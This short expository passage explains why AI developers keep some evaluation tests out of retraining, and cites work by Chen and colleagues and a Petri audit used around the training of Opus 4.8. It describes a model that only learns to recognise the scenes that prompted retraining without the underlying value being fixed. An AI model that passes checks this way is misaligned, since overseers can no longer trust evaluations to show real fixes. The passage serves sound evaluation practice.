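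Developers can check whether retraining has fixed a problem or only hidden it by reserving some tests that they don't use in retraining. If the results improve on the scenes that prompted the retraining but not on different scenes that test the same value, the model has probably learned only to recognise the first set. The reserved tests gradually become less informative, however, if developers use them to choose between repairs, because they are then selecting models that pass those tests. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they relied on a separate Petri audit, which had played no part in the choice, to assess those methods. When they later used Petri to guide the training of Opus 4.8, it could no longer serve as an independent check on the result.
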